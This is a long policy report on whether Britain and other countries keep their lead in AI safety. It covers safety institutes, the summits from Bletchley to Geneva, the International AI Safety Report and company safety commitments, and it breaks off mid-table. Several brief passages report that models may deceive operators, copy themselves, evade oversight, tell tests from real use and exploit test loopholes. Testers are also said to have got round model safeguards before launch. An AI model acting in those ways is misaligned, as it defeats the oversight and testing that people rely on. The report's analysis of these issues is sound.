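# Whether national leadership in AI safety policy lasts: institutes, summits and laws since 2023

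## What it means for a country to lead on AI safety, and how to tell whether it lasts

Since 2023 several governments have tried to lead on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by founding institutes that test AI models, hosting international summits and, in a few places, passing binding laws. Britain moved first. In November 2023 it held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States, Japan, the European Union, South Korea and China have also made bids to lead. It is hard to judge whether a country's lead lasts, because some parts of it can strengthen while others weaken.

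A country's budget for AI safety does not show whether it can get access to the models it wants to test. In 2026, for example, Britain had the money to test the most advanced models but for some weeks could not get access to all of them. The government had set aside £240 million for AISI the year before, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In September 2026, the American company Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without letting AISI test it first. This had never happened with an Anthropic model before, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. By October, AISI was testing the latest models again, according to a minister quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

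### The basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The frontier moves every few months, so an institute that can test only last year's models is no longer testing frontier models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, noted in *Safety first?* (2024) that people dispute the term and have no agreed way to measure which models qualify.

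An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper, listed four areas for early testing:

- whether a model could help someone to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon
- whether it could harm society, for instance through manipulation or biased outputs
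- whether a determined user could break its safeguards
- whether humans could lose control of it, because it could deceive its operators or copy itself

The government said AISI would not certify systems as safe after evaluating them, and would have no say over whether companies released them. Evaluations can also mislead. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that a developer can train a model on the test questions, and that a small change to the product after testing can override the safety features the testers saw.

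Pre-release access is a developer's permission for an outside body to test a model before the public can use it. Testing this early matters because the developer can still fix what the testers find, and because some models cannot be reliably recalled once copies have spread. In 2024 testers could usually send the model prompts and read its answers, but not see the training data. Access also does not give testers control over whether a model is released. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a House of Lords exchange in June 2026 in which a member complained that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before launch, and that the company had launched them anyway. The reply confirmed that AISI had tested both models.

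A safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its current name. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were government bodies with technical experts, a remit limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no power to regulate. They saw some advantage in the lack of regulatory power, since it kept the institutes small, quick and out of political fights. It also means that companies can refuse to cooperate with an institute.

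A summit declaration states what governments jointly believe and intend. It is not a treaty, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration that encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and limit harm, as James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*. The next day, a smaller group that did not include China went a little further. In a statement published by the UK government (2023), ten countries, the European Union and the main Western AI companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models.

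### Companies, laws and meetings

In this report, a country leads on AI safety policy when others rely on its work on the risks of advanced AI and other governments adopt its ideas, institutions or rules. A country can have the best AI companies, pass the strictest law or host the biggest meeting without leading in this sense.

Most frontier AI companies are outside Britain. The chair of Britain's Business and Trade Committee opened a hearing in April 2026 by calling the United States and China probably the two dominant players in frontier AI, and credited Britain with real strengths in research and AI safety. Having the companies does not make a government study their products. In 2024 the American AI safety institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff, by Araujo and colleagues' count, while Britain had put around £100 million into its own. But a country that builds its reputation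 on testing foreign models is vulnerable if it has none of its own. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* warned in July 2026 that without a realistic plan, Britain could lose access to critical technology at the whim of its partners.

Legal authority is a different kind of strength. The European Union's AI Office regulates the Union's whole AI market, a far stronger mandate than any first-wave institute holds. Even so, Araujo and colleagues doubted in 2024 that it would do frontier evaluations except in partnership with the British and Americans, given its staff, money and access to companies. A strict law seems good evidence of leadership if the state enforces it and other countries copy it. If neither happens, the country may just be acting alone.

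A summit gives its host a few days of attention and some influence over a text, but any results come later. Half a year after Bletchley, MPs had heard that AISI could not access some developers' models, despite what the companies had agreed there. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

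### Three kinds of leadership

In *Political leadership and regime formation*, the political scientist Oran Young (1991) distinguished three forms of leadership in the bargaining that produces international institutions. A structural leader turns material power into bargaining strength. An entrepreneurial leader uses negotiating skill to put issues on the agenda and broker a deal. An intellectual leader supplies the ideas that shape how others understand the problem.

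AI safety policy has examples of structural, entrepreneurial and intellectual leadership. The United States has structural power over safety testing because so many of the companies are American. According to accounts that The Indian Express summarised, the White House used that power in September 2026 when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered the likely loss of access. Young had in mind power that brings about an agreement, but the power to withhold models comes from the same source. Britain showed entrepreneurial leadership at Bletchley when it got Washington and Beijing to put their names to the same text. The best example of intellectual leadership is the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.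 Britain commissioned it on behalf of the 30 nations at Bletchley, and AISI hosted its secretariat, as the UK government told Parliament in January 2025.

Young wrote about individual leaders, and his scheme loses something when applied to whole countries. He was also explaining how institutions form, not who stays in front once they exist. But his point that most of the work happens where different kinds of leadership meet still applies well. In the late 1940s, for example, people had ideas for an Antarctic settlement, but no one with enough power or negotiating skill took them up, and the treaty came only in 1959. Britain's position in AI safety rests on ideas and brokerage, with little structural power, so one would expect it to be weakest where Britain needs something that belongs to someone else, such as AI models.

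### Five tests

Applying the same five tests to each country can show which parts of its position have lasted and which have not.

| Test | What it covers | Signs that the position is lasting | Signs that it is weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Budget and technical staff | Funding survives a change of government; specialists stay | Cuts, departures, or testing costs that outgrow the budget |
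| Access | Models from leading developers before release | Developers keep supplying their newest models, with enough time to test them | Models arrive late, in restricted form or not at all |
| Legal footing | A basis in an act of the legislature, which a minister cannot change alone | Parliament writes the body or its powers into law | The government drops, delays or repeals the law |
| Public output | Reports, test results and tools | The body keeps publishing work that outsiders can check and use | It publishes less, later or in less detail |
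| Following abroad | Governments that copy, join or sign | Others keep taking part in joint work | Others leave, stay in name only, or turn to a rival model |

Resources are the easiest of these to count, and probably the least informative alone. The published sums also cover different periods. Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million until 2030 for Britain and $10 million for 2024/2025 for the United States, so comparing the totals directly would exaggerate the gap.

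Access to models is a more informative sign of leadership, but it is harder to observe. In October 2026, ministers announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. They named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not give a full list, and they had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

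A safety body's legal footing depends on whether a statute protects its existence and whether a statute gives it powers. AISI has neither form of statutory backing. It is a directorate of a government department, and developers deal with it voluntarily, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights stressed in IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that another parliamentary committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten critical weaknesses. A law doesn't guarantee leadership, since a government can leave it unenforced, but repealing a law takes longer than changing a non-statutory body by ministerial announcement.

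Britain began well ahead on public output. By October 2024 it was the only first-wave country to have published significant work on concrete evaluations, and it had made its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use. Public output can be a misleading measure, though, because an institute that moves towards national security work may publish less while doing more, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish this from decline.

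Several countries have followed Britain in setting up AI safety institutes, but the number of institutes is a poor measure of what they do together. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counted seven new ones in the two years after Britain's, from the United States to India. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the coordinating role of the institutes' international network as "increasingly nominal", because the United States withdrew from joint testing.

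Other assessments use similar criteria. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) measures national research capacity with six indicators, including a national institution, dedicated funding, an official risk report since 2024 and participation in joint evaluations. These overlap with the tests for resources, output and following abroad. None of the six covers access to unreleased models. Each records only whether something exists, so a country could keep every point even if its institute shrank.

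### Decline, and changes of name

Decline can be absolute or relative. A country declines absolutely when it does less than it used to, for example by employing fewer staff, testing fewer models or publishing fewer reports. It declines relatively when it does as much as before, or more, but others catch up. In November 2023, almost any state testing of frontier models put Britain in front. Once several other governments had institutes, the same work gave it a smaller lead. That is hardly a failure, since Britain had wanted other governments to take part. A country can also decline relative to the technology, which is more worrying. If models multiply and grow more capable while an institute's capacity stays flat, the institute covers less of the risk each year, even if no other country overtakes it.

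A change of name is weaker evidence than either, and should be weighed by comparing the work before and after. Kyle (2025), Britain's technology secretary at the time, explained AISI's change from "safety" to "security" in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The institute would stop working on bias and freedom of speech, and would gain a team on criminal misuse. It would continue to study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and possible dangers from the models themselves. The institute's founding paper of 2023 had already included both safety and security, and the change removes part of one of its four original areas while leaving most of the rest. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the change took civil society's concerns out of scope, and critics are right that some work was lost. But the narrowing was partial, and smaller than the new name alone would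 suggest.

The letter arguably reveals more about the institute's legal basis. Kyle announced the name at a conference in Munich and, in his letter to the committee ten days later, mentioned that he had "instructed" the institute on which models to test, and he needed no vote in Parliament to do either.

### Why three years is a short record

The oldest of these institutes is three years old, and each of the two founding countries has changed governing party once in that time. Governments set budgets years ahead, so a loss of political interest may not affect funding until they set the next one.

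AISI's access to models best shows how hard it is to tell whether leadership lasts. In May 2024, three of the four major developers had reportedly failed to give AISI the models it asked for, and an observer could have concluded that the arrangement had failed. By June 2026, AISI had tested two of the most capable models in the world before launch. It missed one in September, but was testing the newest generation again in October. These dates support different verdicts, and there are too few of them yet to distinguish a trend from a bad month. Some bids for leadership are also unfinished. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit that Britain will host, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The leaders do not meet until 27 November 2027.

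## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva

Burnham's Manchester Compact would be Britain's second attempt to get the world to agree on AI safety. The first, at Bletchley Park, began a series of summits that continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The series moves to Geneva in June 2027, five months before the G20 leaders meet. It has no treaty or permanent secretariat. Each host chooses the theme and leads the drafting, so Britain's original agenda lasts only as long as later hosts want to keep it.

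### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain held the first summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It limited the guest list to 28 countries, the European Union and executives from a handful of companies. All the governments that attended agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, and New Zealand joined a year later.

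Less than half of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) concerns frontier AI. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They worried about people misusing the models and about losing control of models whose aims do not match what humans intended. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risk and to develop national policies on it, including evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing.

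The rest of the declaration covers more than it is known for. The signatories also wanted AI to serve the United Nations' development goals, supported helping poorer countries build their own capacity, and favoured "pro-innovation" regulation. Later hosts who put development or growth first were expanding on aims already in the founding text.

China took no part in the second day's session on testing, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists no Chinese company at the session. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two tracks in the summit series, a large one that includes China and a small one centred on US allies. The split let Britain discuss the practical work with governments more likely to share information, but it also meant that the broad agreement and the testing work could diverge.

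### Seoul, May 2024

Six months later, South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. China Daily reported that leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, co-chaired the leaders' session with President Yoon Suk-yeol, so the summits' founder still had some influence over the agenda.

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all the governments' texts. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, the same governments that had taken part in Bletchley's second-day session. The declaration is fairly general. The signatories made "innovation" and "inclusivity" goals equal to safety, and in an annex they stated their ambition to link the new safety institutes in a network.

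The ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the European Union signed, has the most detailed language on severe risks of any text in the series. Six of its thirteen thematic paragraphs come under the heading of safety. The ministers described two kinds of dangerous capability:

- a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons
- a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission

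The governments also planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risk would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* led with this plan. Thresholds matter because an agreement on "severe risk" doesn't commit anyone to act until governments define where that risk begins.

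China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had both signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new on it. China may have declined to sign because the text was more specific, but one case is not enough to separate the effect of the wording from that of other developments between Beijing and Washington. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of Britain's approach to AI regulation, notes that China did not rule out taking part again, and China did sign in Paris.

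### Paris, February 2025

France wanted the AI Action Summit to be a different kind of event. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* promised "a shift from science fiction to reality", with a week of demonstrations and a showcase of 50 projects serving the public interest. The organisers had involved more than 700 people and organisations in five working groups. One group covered safety, which had been the whole subject at Bletchley, along with trust and security. The other four covered public-interest AI, work, culture and global governance.

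President Emmanuel Macron co-chaired the summit with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the final statement, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). China and India were among the signatories, but the United States and Britain declined to sign.

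The statement covers access to AI, open models, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The only danger from AI that it calls a "risk" is the one to information integrity. The signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul as essential to cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added no new work. They did not mention thresholds, although nine months earlier ministers had set themselves the task of working on them for this summit.

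Britain and the United States explained their refusals differently. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reported that Britain cited its "national interest". The British government added in a short statement that the text did not go far enough on global governance or national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against "excessive regulation" and against working with "authoritarian regimes". The British complaint fits the text, which has one sentence about risk and nothing about weapons or loss of control, though Britain may have been following the United States, where a new president had taken office three weeks before.

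Whatever the motive, the refusal was a poor result for Britain, which had founded the summits. Fifteen months after Bletchley, it had not signed the main agreement of its own series, while 22 of the original 28 countries had, including China. Some of the people who cared most about severe risks were also unhappy with the outcome. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

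### New Delhi, February 2026

India's summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The government built it around seven themes, which it called chakras, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources. Delegations came from over 100 countries, with more than 20 heads of state. A public exhibition ran alongside the talks, and NDTV's *Switzerland to host next AI summit, keen to learn from India* put total participation at nearly 300,000.

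Reports differ on how many signed the New Delhi declaration, because countries kept joining after the summit closed. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports 88 countries and organisations on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 89. The fullest list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 92: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

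The United States and Britain both signed this time, as did China, Russia, Israel and Iran. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the list of signatories. South Africa and Thailand, which had signed in Paris, are also missing.

The declaration they signed contains neither the word "safety" nor the word "risk". In its section on "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognised the importance of security, voluntary industry-led measures and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". The declaration uses "secure" where the title of the summit's working group on the subject had "safe". The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The signatories only "take note" of most of the new platforms and guidelines, which is about the weakest thing a government can do in such a document.

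Nine days before the leaders gathered, officials in Brussels circulated the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that is almost word for word the final text, with a blank for the number of countries. The main question left by that point was who would sign, so the leaders did not strip out the stronger language in a last-minute bargain.

Press coverage is an unreliable guide here. NDTV described the declaration as placing strong emphasis on safety and regulation. Neither word is in it.

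### From "safety" to "action" to "impact"

Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a 2026 position paper by Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu of the research group Lexsi Labs, uses this sequence as one sign of a wider retreat from checking for catastrophic risks. A summit's name is weak evidence, as an institute's is, and the wording that governments agreed is a better test. The word counts below leave out titles and headings, and include compounds such as "risk-based".

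| Text | Signatories | Uses of "safety" | Uses of "risk" | Most serious harm named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries, EU | 12 | 18 | "Catastrophic" harm from misuse or loss of control |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 countries, EU | 8 | 4 | None in particular |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries, EU | 20 | 22 | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade oversight |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | 4 | 1 | Damage to information integrity |
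| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, EU, one UN agency | 0 | 0 | None |

The wording of the summit texts supports the claim that the series moved away from safety, though less steadily than one would guess from the summits' names. South Korea dropped "safety" from the title of its summit, but ministers at the summit still signed the most specific text on severe risks so far. The texts turned away from safety between Seoul and Paris, and moved further from it in New Delhi.

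Counting words is a crude measure. The ministers' statement is longer than some of the others, and one of its uses of "safety" is in "social safety nets". Governments can also keep working on a subject that their declaration leaves out. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, wrote in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that the New Delhi summit would showcase the report, so the science of severe risks did get a place at the event. But governments no longer issued a joint political statement acknowledging those risks and saying they meant to act on them. That seems a real loss, because at Bletchley the statement was the main thing the governments produced together.

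Seth and Sankarapu say that each shift had an independent cause, so it would be wrong to read the sequence as a joint decision that severe risks no longer mattered. France was competing for investment and wanted to show that Europe could build AI as well as regulate it. A few weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best, and governments had started to back their own leading AI companies. The new US administration was hostile to regulation. India mainly wanted to get affordable AI to people who did not have it.

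I don't think that helps Britain's claim to lasting leadership, however.

If two hosts with quite different priorities both set aside AI safety, the subject Britain founded the summits to discuss, then Britain never had much control over the agenda. Hosts who drop the subject for separate reasons are also harder to deal with than a single opponent, because persuading one does not persuade the next.

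The wider attendance is a better defence of the later summits. Three African countries signed at Bletchley, seven in Paris and twelve in New Delhi. People in those countries will live with AI systems built by companies elsewhere, and a few rich states had no obvious right to settle the agenda for them. Their governments may well care more this decade about cheap access to computing power, training for officials and models that work in local languages than about a threshold for self-copying software. A summit that ignored these priorities would have had trouble keeping those countries involved.

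It is less clear that the summits had to drop the language on catastrophic risk to gain more signatories. At Bletchley, governments as different as China, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United States all accepted the word "catastrophic". Nobody knows whether 90 countries would have accepted it in 2026, since the draft that circulated before New Delhi did not include it. The 90 signatures on a text full of voluntary measures show that governments want to take part, which has some value, but they are weak evidence that any country has adopted another's policy.

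### What France and India kept

France and India each had a safety institute by the end of their turn as summit host. The French government announced INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, on 31 January 2025. INESIA brings together existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, without creating a new legal entity. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the Indian AI Safety Institute a day earlier. It uses a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small centre distributes work to universities and other partners.

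Both announcements came less than two weeks before the Paris summit, which the two countries chaired together. Britain had similarly launched AISI at Bletchley. A summit gives ministers a deadline and an audience, and an institute is a convenient thing to announce. But the French institute starts with a weak legal footing. It is a partnership of existing bodies, which is quick to set up, but a later government could let it fade without having to abolish anything.

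The hosts' larger gains had little to do with safety. In Paris, Macron announced nearly €110 billion of private investment pledges for AI in France, and the government launched Current AI, a foundation for open data and tools, with $400 million. Nolan reported a "$200 billion boost" from the New Delhi summit. These sums help explain why countries want to host summits and why a host might prefer a programme that appeals to investors.

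### Geneva, and what passes to the next host

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The second priority brings back the word "safe", but nothing published so far commits the summit to addressing severe risks or the thresholds left over from Seoul. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will coordinate the preparations as the government's delegate.

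Hosting a summit costs relatively little. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs, a small fraction of the £240 million that Britain set aside for AISI. The Council expects hosting to help Switzerland shape the debate on AI governance and to strengthen its reputation for research and innovation. President Guy Parmelin also hopes that smaller nations will organise so that a few major powers do not control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

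Swiss officials seem to have noticed that little carries over from one summit to the next. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* records that they told civil society groups they want to help establish continuity for the series' outcomes. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, has spoken of building "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). They will have competition from the United Nations, which held its own first Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported that Rösti called there for a process open to more than governments. The signatories in Paris had backed the UN dialogue by name.

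Host countries hand over the practical side of running the summits quite well. Britain co-chaired in Seoul and India co-chaired in Paris. Switzerland prepared its bid with India and plans to work with the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Japan has shown interest in hosting later. The series is not about to collapse, since it has hosts lined up two years ahead.

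The content carries over from one summit to the next much less well. In Seoul, governments said they were building on Bletchley, and in Paris they praised both earlier summits. The New Delhi declaration mentions none of its predecessors. A host therefore gets about a year of influence over what governments discuss, and keeps whatever the attention helps it build at home. It cannot bind the next host to its subject. Britain could not do so even though it co-chaired the Seoul summit and ministers had signed a work plan.

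Eighteen countries, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and Ukraine, signed the broadest text at all four summits. Some of the most powerful countries have been less consistent, with Britain, the United States and China each missing one. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates are among the eighteen, but they signed both the strongest warnings and the blandest texts, so their record is little guide to which kind they will write.

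## The scientific report, company commitments and institute network that came out of the summits

The Bletchley and Seoul summits produced declarations, which require little of governments after signing, but they also started three projects that need staff and money every year: a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, a set of promises by AI companies about their own models, and a network of safety institutes. All three have continued since the summits, though the United States has pulled back from two, and many of the companies' promises are too vague to check.

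### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio's team wrote the report that Britain commissioned for the governments at Bletchley. They released an interim version at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. They published two shorter updates that autumn and a second full edition in February 2026, about two weeks before leaders met in New Delhi. Over the same period the summit texts moved away from safety, so the report has stayed closer to that subject than the summits have.

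According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 30 people write the report under Bengio's direction. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior researchers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition, which discusses the risks of models like theirs. The writers decide which comments to accept. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the report contains no policy recommendations.

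This makes it easy for governments to take part, since they can nominate an expert without agreeing to anything in the report. A long list of participants is therefore no evidence that they agree on what to do. The list has changed little since the Bletchley summit. Of the 28 countries there, 27 nominated someone to the 2026 panel, including China, and Mexico and New Zealand have joined them. The exception is the United States, which backed the 2025 edition but declined to back this one.

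The International AI Safety Report depends heavily on Britain. The British government commissioned the 2026 edition as well, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), so the project survived the change of governing party in 2024. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work at AISI, and the other five work at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The report is Crown copyright. Nothing in it commits Britain to pay for a third edition, and it is unclear who would take over if Britain stopped.

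Bengio's team narrowed the report in 2026 to risks that arise at the frontier of AI, partly to complement a scientific panel that the United Nations has set up. The previous edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition found that models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests. This matters for the safety institutes because testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

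The UN panel has a stronger mandate than the British-backed report. All 193 member states established it by resolution, and it has 40 researchers from different disciplines and regions (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). It released its first assessment on 1 July 2026, days before the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

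For now the UN panel assesses AI and its effects on humanity in general, while Bengio's report goes deeper into a few severe risks. Having Bengio in both should make it easier to keep them consistent, though it also makes both depend a good deal on him. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, complained that such scientific efforts had been moving largely in isolation, and wanted the UN process to connect them. If that happens, Britain's report may become one contribution among several, which would reduce Britain's lead but spread the idea it backed at Bletchley.

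### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Britain published the text and added more signatories in February 2025, according to the update note on its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The resulting 20 signatories include most of the leading American developers and three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

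*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) and the law firm Freshfields both set out what the companies agreed to do:

- assess the risks of their frontier models throughout a model's life, including before they deploy it
- define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it
- explain what they would do if a model reached a threshold
- not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds
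- publish all this in a safety framework, with details of the thresholds due before the Paris summit of February 2025

The fourth promise is the strongest, since it could stop a company from releasing a product. But each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. Governments planned at Seoul to work on their own thresholds but left them out of the Paris text, so there is no common standard for judging the companies' choices.

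The commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* points out. The summit got more companies to promise to adopt such frameworks by a fixed date.

Twelve of the 20 companies published a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists them. The other eight, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Many of the twelve published late or close to the deadline. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced over half of the frameworks in 2025. An older METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had 11 policies, one of them only a draft from Elon Musk's xAI.

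*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found 12 companies with published frameworks in May 2025, and researchers were still using that figure in December. The 60 per cent rate understates the coverage in one respect, because the 12 include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. But no Chinese signatory published a framework, which is a serious gap because Chinese companies are now among the main developers.

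The easiest part of the commitments to check is whether a company has published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the content of the 12 published frameworks, scoring each on 65 weighted criteria. These cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them, and they draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, and many elements were missing or poorly specified.

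Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in a field this young. Airline regulators, by comparison, have had decades to work out what a good safety plan looks like. Stelling and colleagues also complain that many commitments were so vague that a reader could not predict what the company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Inexperience is a weaker excuse for this, because even a new industry can write commitments that others can check.

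It is harder still to establish whether companies follow their own frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* says that this often remains unclear to customers, governments and the public, and recommends that outsiders review compliance. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had committed to commission such reviews by May 2025. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* summarises some evidence on how well companies kept earlier voluntary promises. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Protecting weights matters a great deal for severe risks, because someone who stole them could run the model without the company's safeguards.

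Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic revised its policy in ways that outside observers thought weakened it, and no external body had the standing to object, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* noted.

The commitments may matter most as a basis for laws. Stelling and colleagues observed that new legislation increasingly builds the frameworks into reporting requirements. A legislator who wants companies to publish a safety plan and report against it can start from a document that most large Western developers already have. This gives the Seoul text some lasting influence even though nobody could enforce it, but it also makes the vagueness of the existing frameworks a bigger problem.

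### A network of ten members

Governments launched the network of safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The United States was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

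The network still had the same ten members in July 2026. India had set up an institute in the meantime but had not joined. Membership does not require a dedicated institute. Kenya takes part through a government office, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found no dedicated institute anywhere in Africa. China is not a member, but it helps to advise on the scientific report, which the United States, a member, does not.

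In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The department presented this as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The joint tests had concentrated on method from the start, so the new name fits much of the earlier work, though it no longer mentions safety as the purpose.

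### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Leading members | Models | Tasks | American part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a knowledge test in 14 languages | Joint leader |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking tasks | Input to the analysis |
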